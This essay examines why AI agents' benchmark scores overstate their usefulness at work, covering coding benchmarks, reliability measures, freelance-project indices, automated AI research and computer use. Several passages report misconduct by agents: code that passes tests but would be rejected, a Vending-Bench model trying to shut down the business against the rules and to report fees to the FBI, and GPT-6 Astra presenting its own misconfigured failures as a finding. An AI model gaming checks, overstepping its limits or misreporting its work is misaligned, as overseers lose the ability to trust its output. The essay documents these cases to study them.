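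Patel remarked that people usually see severe consequences of failure as particular to driving. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or once in seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He then took Karpathy's point further, arguing that an agent writing code constantly would do seven years' worth of work in far less time. The comparison is convincing for code that goes straight into an important system. But a company can usually test and review code before releasing it, whereas a passenger cannot review a turn before the car makes it. A coding agent can therefore be worth using with far fewer nines of reliability than a driverless car, provided that checking its work takes less time than doing it.

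Patel also argued that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving cars down a different road. He said language and vision models already have much of this, so moving them into a new line of work might be more like taking a working self-driving system to another city. Karpathy was not fully convinced. He agreed that the models have a more general intelligence, and that building a system for one narrow purpose may even be harder in some ways, but he said they still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers must fill. Neither could say how much of that work was already done, and the comparison with a new city depends on the answer.

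Karpathy largely agreed with Patel that agents cost less to expand than robotaxis, since running another agent session takes only some computing time rather than another car. He said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", so he expected software to spread much faster. He added that laws, insurance and public attitudes could still slow agents down, and wondered what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be.

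Karpathy also disagreed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he did not think it was finished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and in October 2025 he thought Waymo still had too few cars and was not economical, though he admitted he didn't know the details of its operation. His standard for self-driving was a world in which people no longer need to get a driver's license. A taxi service could carry passengers safely in dozens of cities and still fall short of that. If agents follow the same path, they could do a great deal of paid work long before they meet his standard for being finished.

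## Why high test scores did not mean dependable work

Ilya Sutskever was also puzzled that models did very well on tests he considered hard, yet their effect on the economy seemed to lag far behind. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that a model asked to fix a bug can introduce a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first bug, and the user can go back and forth between the two. Sutskever said he wasn't sure how this was possible.

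The same could easily happen with the coupon bug. Suppose the agent stops the checkout from subtracting a coupon twice by deleting a line that also marks the coupon as used. The total is now right, but customers can reuse the coupon. When someone complains, the agent restores the line and the double discount returns. A test that checked only the total would have passed the first repair.

Sutskever had two possible explanations. The first, which he called more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, so they miss basic things. The second concerns how companies choose what to train on. Pre-training uses as much text as possible, so nobody has to choose carefully. For reinforcement learning, people have to build environments, each consisting of tasks and a way to score them, and Sutskever had heard that every company had teams doing this. They want the next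 model to look good on the published tests, so they build environments that resemble those tests, perhaps without meaning to. If practice on these tasks carries over poorly to other kinds of problems, scores rise much faster than usefulness.

Sutskever compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. Another student practices for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

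The analogy shows why a contest result can be a poor guide to other work. It doesn't show that the 10,000 hours did harm, because the second student was probably more talented to begin with. When Patel asked what that student had before starting to practice, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. The story therefore fits his explanation about test-like training better than the one about single-mindedness.

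Patel saw two possible remedies. Companies could build many more environments, including some that reward good judgment about a whole codebase, or researchers could find a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. The choice matters for Karpathy's estimate of a decade. Companies already know how to build environments, so the first remedy would improve agents steadily, one kind of work after another, but nobody can predict when researchers will discover the method that the second requires.

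### Five causes of the same gap

An agent can do better on a test than at work for several reasons, some of them unrelated to how well it generalizes.

| Cause | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The model recalls an answer it has seen | Use questions written after training |
| Training aimed at the test | The model has practiced very similar tasks | Change the kind of task but not the skill it needs |
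| Missing context | The test supplies facts that an employee would have to find out | Give the agent a real workplace's files and requests |
| Unreliable repetition | The agent succeeds once but not every time | Run the same task many times |
| Scoring that ignores quality | The work passes the check but an expert would reject it | Have an expert judge the work |

These causes call for different remedies. An agent that generalized better still would not know the accountant's rule for refunds if nobody had told it. None of the studies below tests Sutskever's idea that reinforcement learning itself narrows a model. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

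### Code that passes the tests

Much of the evidence on scoring comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and a program checks whether the project's tests then pass. Those tests don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. The maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care a great deal about both.

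METR first looked at this difference in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects and then reviewed the results by hand. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the changes they reviewed could be added to the project as it stood. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The researchers estimated that a change that passed the tests would take about 26 minutes to bring up to standard, roughly a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task, so the agent had done some useful work, but much less than its score suggested.

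In a larger study from March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, as The Decoder reported. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Maintainers don't always agree, so the researchers also had them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted. If maintainers approved 70 percent of the human-written changes and 35 percent of the AI's, for example, the AI would score 50 percent. The result was still about half after this adjustment.

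According to daily.dev's summary of the study, maintainers rejected some changes for poor quality and others because they broke unrelated code or failed at their main task. These last failures resemble the bug Sutskever described. The study is good evidence that the scoring missed important faults. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, as METR itself acknowledges, because the agents could not revise their work in response to maintainers' comments the way a human programmer can. The agents also all dated from 2025 or earlier, before the improvement that changed Karpathy's mind about coding.

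Automated tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote many of these tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the leading models it checked could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This is direct evidence that the training data included test questions, but it doesn't show how much they raised the models' scores.

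Some newer benchmarks try to measure what maintainers want. FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition published in June 2026, assesses whether a maintainer would merge a change. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the hardest part, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). On a second version of the benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1 and 49.1 percent for its successor, released in November. The June figure isn't comparable because the benchmark changed, but the gain between the two later models suggests that code quality is also improving, without a new theory of generalization. This fits Patel's first remedy. The benchmark also gives companies another test to aim for.

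### Doing the same task again

An average score can hide how often an agent succeeds at one task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues addressed this in *τ-bench* (usually written tau-bench, 2024). The agent plays a customer-service worker at a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has rules to follow and tools for changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with what it should contain.

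The benchmark's main contribution was a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for one task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes. An agent that succeeded in 6 of 8 trials would have 15 successful pairs out of 28, so its pass^2 would be about 54 percent. Many coding benchmarks had instead reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. Pass@k matters to an employer who can check the answers and keep the best one, but a customer asking for a refund gets only one attempt.

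GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent of them eight times in a row. The figure for eight in a row would be only about 2 percent if every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, and 61 percent if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. The real result lies between these, so the model was reliable on some tasks but inconsistent on many others. This is clear evidence that inconsistency across repeated attempts was a separate cause of undependable work, though it comes from a model that was old by 2026.

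In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs tested models on a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine business. Each model began with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each day's tasks were simple, but a full run could involve more than 20 million tokens. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with.

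In that run the model assumed an order had arrived before it had, and then could not stock the machine. It decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. Every model in the study had runs that went off course, and few of those recovered.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation in Vending-Bench between when a model's context window filled up and when its run failed, so a larger window alone would probably not have helped. The failures look more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. The average was better than the human result, so Vending-Bench is evidence of poor reliability more than of poor ability, and an owner would want to know about the worst run before letting a model manage the account.

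A group at Princeton University tried to measure reliability more broadly. Its leader, Narayanan, said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs, and that his team studies what else matters when people put agents to work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures in four categories: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in the task or its surroundings, whether its failures can be predicted, and how much harm they do.

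A study published in February 2026 tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports the view that one reason high scores did not mean dependable work was that agents could not repeat their successes consistently. The study also raises the problem of undetected errors. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time but gives no useful sign of which answers are wrong, a manager has to check all of them. The study doesn't cover the much stronger models released in the following months.

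### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) avoids several of these problems by using work that somebody paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. A typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

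The first results were very low. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that Manus, a general-purpose agent, came top with 2.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. Rates then rose quickly.

| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
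| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure first appeared as 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained that US export controls had interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22. The November figure comes from Anthropic, whose table gives 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was therefore well ahead of other leading models, and its 41.3 percent was not typical of them.

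Some of the earlier rise came from a better setup and not from the models alone. For the July results, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and comparing them with the brief, and the first agent then revised its work. The evaluators added this step because agents tended to be too optimistic about what they had produced, and it improved the results. So part of what looked like missing ability was a failure to check. But GPT-5.5 still reached only 6.3 percent with much the same help, so the choice of model mattered a lot. (Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more.)

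The Remote Labor Index is strong evidence that agents produced poor work even when they had a clear brief and all the files. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the index, reports that 45.6 percent of the failures in the first round involved work below a professional standard and 35.7 percent involved incomplete or malformed work. Missing knowledge of a client's business can't explain many of these failures, since the projects are self-contained.

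An automated judge would have missed many of the faults. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but that model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge calibrated on older models, and it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated score can be quite good for comparing models even when it is badly wrong about whether their work is good enough.

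Agents do worse on METR's tasks the longer the tasks take people, but their success on the RLI does not fall with the length of the project. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon of many hours on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a short job of another kind.

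Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like those in the RLI are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Employees often have to work out what the brief should be, instead of starting with a finished one as freelancers do.

### Tasks with no automatic check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, some of which required models to gather context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but the researchers say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted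 it. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. More background about Epoch might not have prevented that mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), a follow-up, tested six models, and again none met the employee standard.

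METR found a similar pattern in November 2026 when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Such scores are hard to supply when nobody can define success exactly, or when success can take years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

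In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

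There is good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing growth would require measuring both kinds of work repeatedly on a comparable scale. The RLI provides some evidence against growth, since human evaluators judge the work and the best rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. But its projects come with clear briefs, so they fall somewhere between a coding test and a research program.

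Karpathy's hiring test includes some work that is easy to score automatically and some that isn't. At the online shop, a program can check within seconds whether a coupon comes off the total once or twice. Deciding which of fifty complaints to deal with first may affect sales only months later, when prices, advertising and the season have also changed, so that decision would be very hard to score for training.

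## Coding agents on unfamiliar code and new research

Karpathy's doubts about agents came partly from writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. He spent a little over a month on it, wrote much of it himself with help from autocomplete, and released it in October 2025, a day or two before he spoke to Patel. In a post that Willison quotes, he called the coding agents Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" for the project.

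### What went wrong with nanochat

Nanochat trains its model on eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each chip processes different text and computes its own corrections to the weights, which then have to be combined. Programmers who use PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, usually leave this to a component called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy didn't need it because he had written his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept trying to get him to use the standard component, and he told Patel that they "couldn't get past that".

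They also added error handling throughout the code, as if it were going into a commercial product, though Karpathy had deliberately made assumptions that let him leave it out. They used outdated functions several times. He could have cleaned up after them, but he didn't think the result was worth the work. He also disliked explaining in English what he wanted. It was quicker to go to the right line, type a few letters and let autocomplete do the rest.

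Agents did help with two parts of nanochat. One was the code that generates a report, which was routine and not critical. The other was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Karpathy was rewriting it in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to, and he let a model write some of the code. He noted that the internet has a lot of Rust code. But he also had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the new version against, which may have mattered just as much.

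This is one programmer's account of one project, and he had strong opinions about how the code should look. He gave no record of what he told the agents, so it is hard to know whether a page of instructions would have prevented some of the trouble. He was happier with GPT-5 Pro, a slower model. He sometimes pasted in the entire project, waited 20 minutes and got answers he found surprisingly good compared with a year earlier.

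### What counts as off-distribution

Karpathy's explanation was that agents do badly on code unlike their training data, which researchers call off-distribution code. This problem is easy to confuse with other reasons an agent might struggle.

Difficult or private code can still be familiar to a model. A hard problem from a programming contest may resemble thousands of others in the training text. The code for an online shop's checkout may never have appeared on the internet, but if its programmers built it in the usual way, the training text contains many programs like it.

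Unconventional code uses familiar parts in an unusual arrangement. Suppose the shop records a coupon as an item in the basket with a negative price. An agent that expects a separate discount field might add one, and the customer would get the discount twice. The agent has to notice that the usual solution is wrong for this shop, even though nothing here is difficult or new to computer science.

Nanochat was mostly unconventional in this way. Patel pointed out that its techniques had appeared in papers and perhaps in other people's code. Karpathy agreed that the models had learned about these techniques, but said they could not fit them into his project, with its particular assumptions. A new method for training models would be further from the agents' own training text, which would contain no example of it. Nanochat is therefore better evidence of how agents work in somebody else's unusual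 code than of whether they can invent things.

### Too much memory?

Karpathy thought the agents misunderstood his code because they remembered too well how people usually write such programs. Even with his custom routine available to read, they followed the habit they had learned from the internet. He thought models with less stored knowledge might handle unfamiliar material better.

Karpathy's proposed remedy was a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the procedures for solving problems but loses most of the facts. It would look facts up when needed and recognize gaps in its knowledge. He guessed that about a billion weights would be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of the time. He argued that much of a large model's capacity goes into compressing the worthless text that makes up most of the internet. Developers could use a strong model to select better training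 text, then train a small model to imitate a larger one. He would keep some basic knowledge in the model, because having to look everything up would repeatedly interrupt its reasoning.

Part of the argument compared models with people. A model can memorize a long string of random characters after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do. Karpathy considered people's weaker memory an advantage, because it forces them to look for patterns.

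But knowledge and skill may be hard to separate completely. An agent has to know what the standard component does to recognize that nanochat's routine does the same job. Patel accepted the idea of a core and questioned only why it needed as many as a billion weights, since models much smaller than the original GPT-4 had already surpassed it. Mowshowitz thought sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example, was the more important difference.

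Karpathy offered no direct test, which would compare two models that reason equally well but differ in how much they have memorized. Fortune (2026) reported that coding agents had improved enough by December 2025 to change his opinion of them. They apparently improved without anyone first building a cognitive core.

### Tests of memory and unfamiliar code

Scale AI's benchmark SWE-bench Pro, introduced in September 2025, tests models on both public and private code. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 software projects. Some of the projects are public, under licenses that discourage companies from training on them, and 18 are private projects owned by startups. GPT-5 solved about 23 percent of the public problems and about 15 percent of the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23 percent of the public problems and about 18 percent of the private ones.

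Some of that drop may be because the models remembered the public code, but the private projects could also be harder to work with. Both models failed on more than three quarters of the public problems, so any familiarity with that code had not helped them much.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for memorization more directly in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models the description of a bug, without any of the code, and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent on projects outside that benchmark. Even 53 percent is high, presumably because bug reports often indicate where the problem is. The 23-point gap looks like memorization, which fits OpenAI's later finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. However, the test covered only finding the right file, which is the first step of a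 repair.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models in programming languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, each a single character. Models that scored 85 to 95 percent on standard coding tests scored 0 to 11 percent on equivalent problems in these languages, a drop that Karpathy's explanation predicts. But the inventors of such languages often made them awkward on purpose, and a good Python programmer would also be slow in Brainfuck, so the test combines unfamiliarity with difficulty.

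All three studies tested models from 2025 or early 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to how large these gaps were by December 2026.

### From nanochat to AI research

Patel connected the nanochat story to forecasts of very rapid AI progress, many of which assume that AI will take over AI research. A company could then run a million copies of a good researcher, all looking for small improvements to the next model. Patel said that if agents were especially bad at this kind of work, such rapid progress looked less likely to come soon. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". Agents were not very good at "code that has never been written before", and building better models means writing such code.

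He also doubted there would be a clear moment when AI began to improve itself. Compilers, code editors and search engines had been speeding programmers up for decades, and he saw agents as a continuation of that trend.

A lot of AI research consists of changing one setting, training a model, comparing the result with the last one and trying again. An agent could do much of this even if it were useless at designing a new kind of network. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that AI research consists mainly of code nobody has written before.

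### Autoresearch

Karpathy demonstrated this himself in March 2026, using nanochat, when he released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the prediction improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries another change. VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments and reduced the prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

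Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a drop of 11 percent. The starting figure matches the 4 March record on the public leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) documentation. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned, but the agent found mistakes he had missed.

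One commenter reasonably worried that so many experiments would exploit quirks in the text used for scoring. But at least some of the improvement was real, because the gains carried over to a larger model and the leaderboard uses a different score from the one the agent was trying to improve.

It is less clear how inventive the agent was. According to the leaderboard, people had already cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 with one change, switching to a better set of training text. That saved more than three times as much as the agent's 20 changes combined, though it came first, when there was more time to save. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically searching through designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

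VentureBeat also described a network of 35 agents that took 17 hours to rediscover techniques that human researchers had spent nearly eight years developing. The models behind the agents had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of those techniques, which makes the result much less impressive.

Autoresearch is therefore consistent with what Karpathy said about unconventional code, because the agent had a much smaller program to work on, a number to improve, and no requirement to write code to his taste. But it weakens the inference he drew, because the agent did useful AI research without supervision. By then he expected every leading lab to use agents this way and called the remaining work "just engineering", though he acknowledged that their training code is far larger. Kahn notes that the agent was improving a much smaller model rather than itself.

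### Choosing experiments

Trying 700 things to find 20 that work is practical when each takes five minutes. A company training a leading model can't run that many experiments at full scale, so it matters whether an agent can tell in advance which ones are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, using eight AI research tasks that they created from scratch and that have no solutions online. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, which is the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

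Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The standard for each task was the best human attempt. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier would be 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

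The multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The newest models were reaching good results much sooner, but final scores, ignoring how much computing the models used, had kept doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. A forecast based on the multiplier would therefore predict much faster progress than one based on final scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

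TasteVal is a serious problem for Karpathy's inference, because its tasks were new and the best model still beat specialists. It doesn't test the choice of what to work on, since Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem. They also designed the tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback.

Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and other human researchers reached an estimated 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and propose what to do next. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but fell far short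 on the specific approaches.

Both studies measure success by agreement with people, so a model would score poorly for a good idea that nobody else liked. But *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Has AI research sped up?

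The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work there, including about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

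METR's estimate depends heavily on the method. It uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices in the analysis produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't settle which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

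METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for these risks.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). That is hard to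 reconcile with the October report unless the change was very recent or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

Google's figures show that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without obviously speeding up. Thomas Kwa of METR has explained why more code need not mean research that is faster by the same amount. If researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try and what the results mean, even instant coding can only double their pace. The best models' skill at choosing experiments matters so much because it begins to speed up the other half.

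Karpathy was right in October 2025 that no explosion was about to happen, and a doubling of pace is still not one. But he expected agents' weakness in new code to hold AI research back for longer than it did. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If the pace stayed at double and the speedup applied to the problems on Karpathy's list, ten years of work at the old speed would take five. It is far from certain that the speedup applies to those problems, since METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers.

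### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a cleaner test of novelty, because their proofs cannot have been in the training text. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

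Some of the results were algorithms. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that one of them multiplies very large whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, so the model was not repeating a habit it had learned from the internet, unlike the agents Karpathy described, which kept using the standard component. The model had an advantage over the agents on nanochat, because a proof doesn't have to fit into 8,000 lines of somebody else's code.

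It also helps that a computer can check much of this work. About 45 percent of the papers came with code for a proof checker such as Lean, according to the Xena Project (2026), which formalizes mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. A program can also score each autoresearch experiment and each TasteVal submission, but it can't determine which research question is worth the next year of work.

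Automatic checking makes a low success rate tolerable. Karpathy could ignore about 680 failed experiments because the program had already discarded them, and a mathematician can benefit from the proofs that work without reading thousands that failed. Karpathy wrote in March that agents could work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". His complaints about the agents' code for nanochat were mostly about how well it fitted the project, which automated tests don't measure.

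## Using a computer through its screen

Karpathy told Patel that agents "can't do computer use" and were "not multimodal enough". Both complaints matter for office work, because most office software is made for people who can see the screen.

Computer use means operating software through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Suppose the online shop owes a customer a refund. An agent could send the payment company's system a message in a fixed format through an API (application programming interface), or type a command if the company supplies a tool for that. Both methods use only text. With computer use, the agent opens the payment company's website, finds the order and clicks the refund button, as an employee would.

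### One click at a time

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to fill in the June total in a spreadsheet of office supply spending and save the file. The agent reads the three June figures, 130, 52 and 18, from a screenshot and adds them to get 200. It then finds the empty cell in the screenshot, gives its position as the coordinates (210, 237), clicks there, types 200 and presses Enter. Finally, it uses another screenshot to check that the number is in the right cell and that the program has saved the file.

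If the agent reads 52 as 62, it will enter 210, and the last screenshot will look normal. If it clicks slightly too high, it will replace the June figure for tape. If the page moves after the screenshot, even an accurate click can hit the wrong thing. These errors add up over a long job, as they do in coding, but they can be harder to catch, because a bug often makes a program fail a test, while a misread number may leave no sign that anything is wrong.

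When Karpathy called agents "not multimodal enough", he didn't say whether he meant images, sound or video. He was probably complaining about the models of the time, since he thought transformers could learn from almost any kind of data. For computer use, the important skills are reading small details in a picture and keeping up with a changing screen.

### OSWorld

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced with 369 tasks. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt, with ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. A much longer one is to grade students' multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine,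 such as the contents of a saved file, regardless of how the agent got there.

People completed about 72 percent of the OSWorld tasks, while the best model in the original study completed 12 percent. In July 2025 the OSWorld team corrected many of the tasks and released the revised set as OSWorld-Verified.

| Date of score | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 20% |
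| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 31.3% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The first figure is approximate and comes from AIgazine, a website that credits staff at Anthropic. The others are official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. OpenAI's entry is for the version of Operator's model that the company offered to developers, so it gives a rough idea of what Operator could do.

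Karpathy's claim that agents "can't" use a computer was therefore already too strong for short tasks. Two weeks before his interview appeared, a system from the company Simular had scored 69.9 percent on OSWorld, close to the human score, by making ten attempts at each task with GPT-5 and choosing among them. But he was talking about an employee's work, and OSWorld's tasks took people a median of about two minutes.

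Epoch AI went through every task and found that the scores reveal less about how well agents use a screen than they seem to. About 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In another 30 percent, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task, for example, is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets when its setup included no tool for running code.

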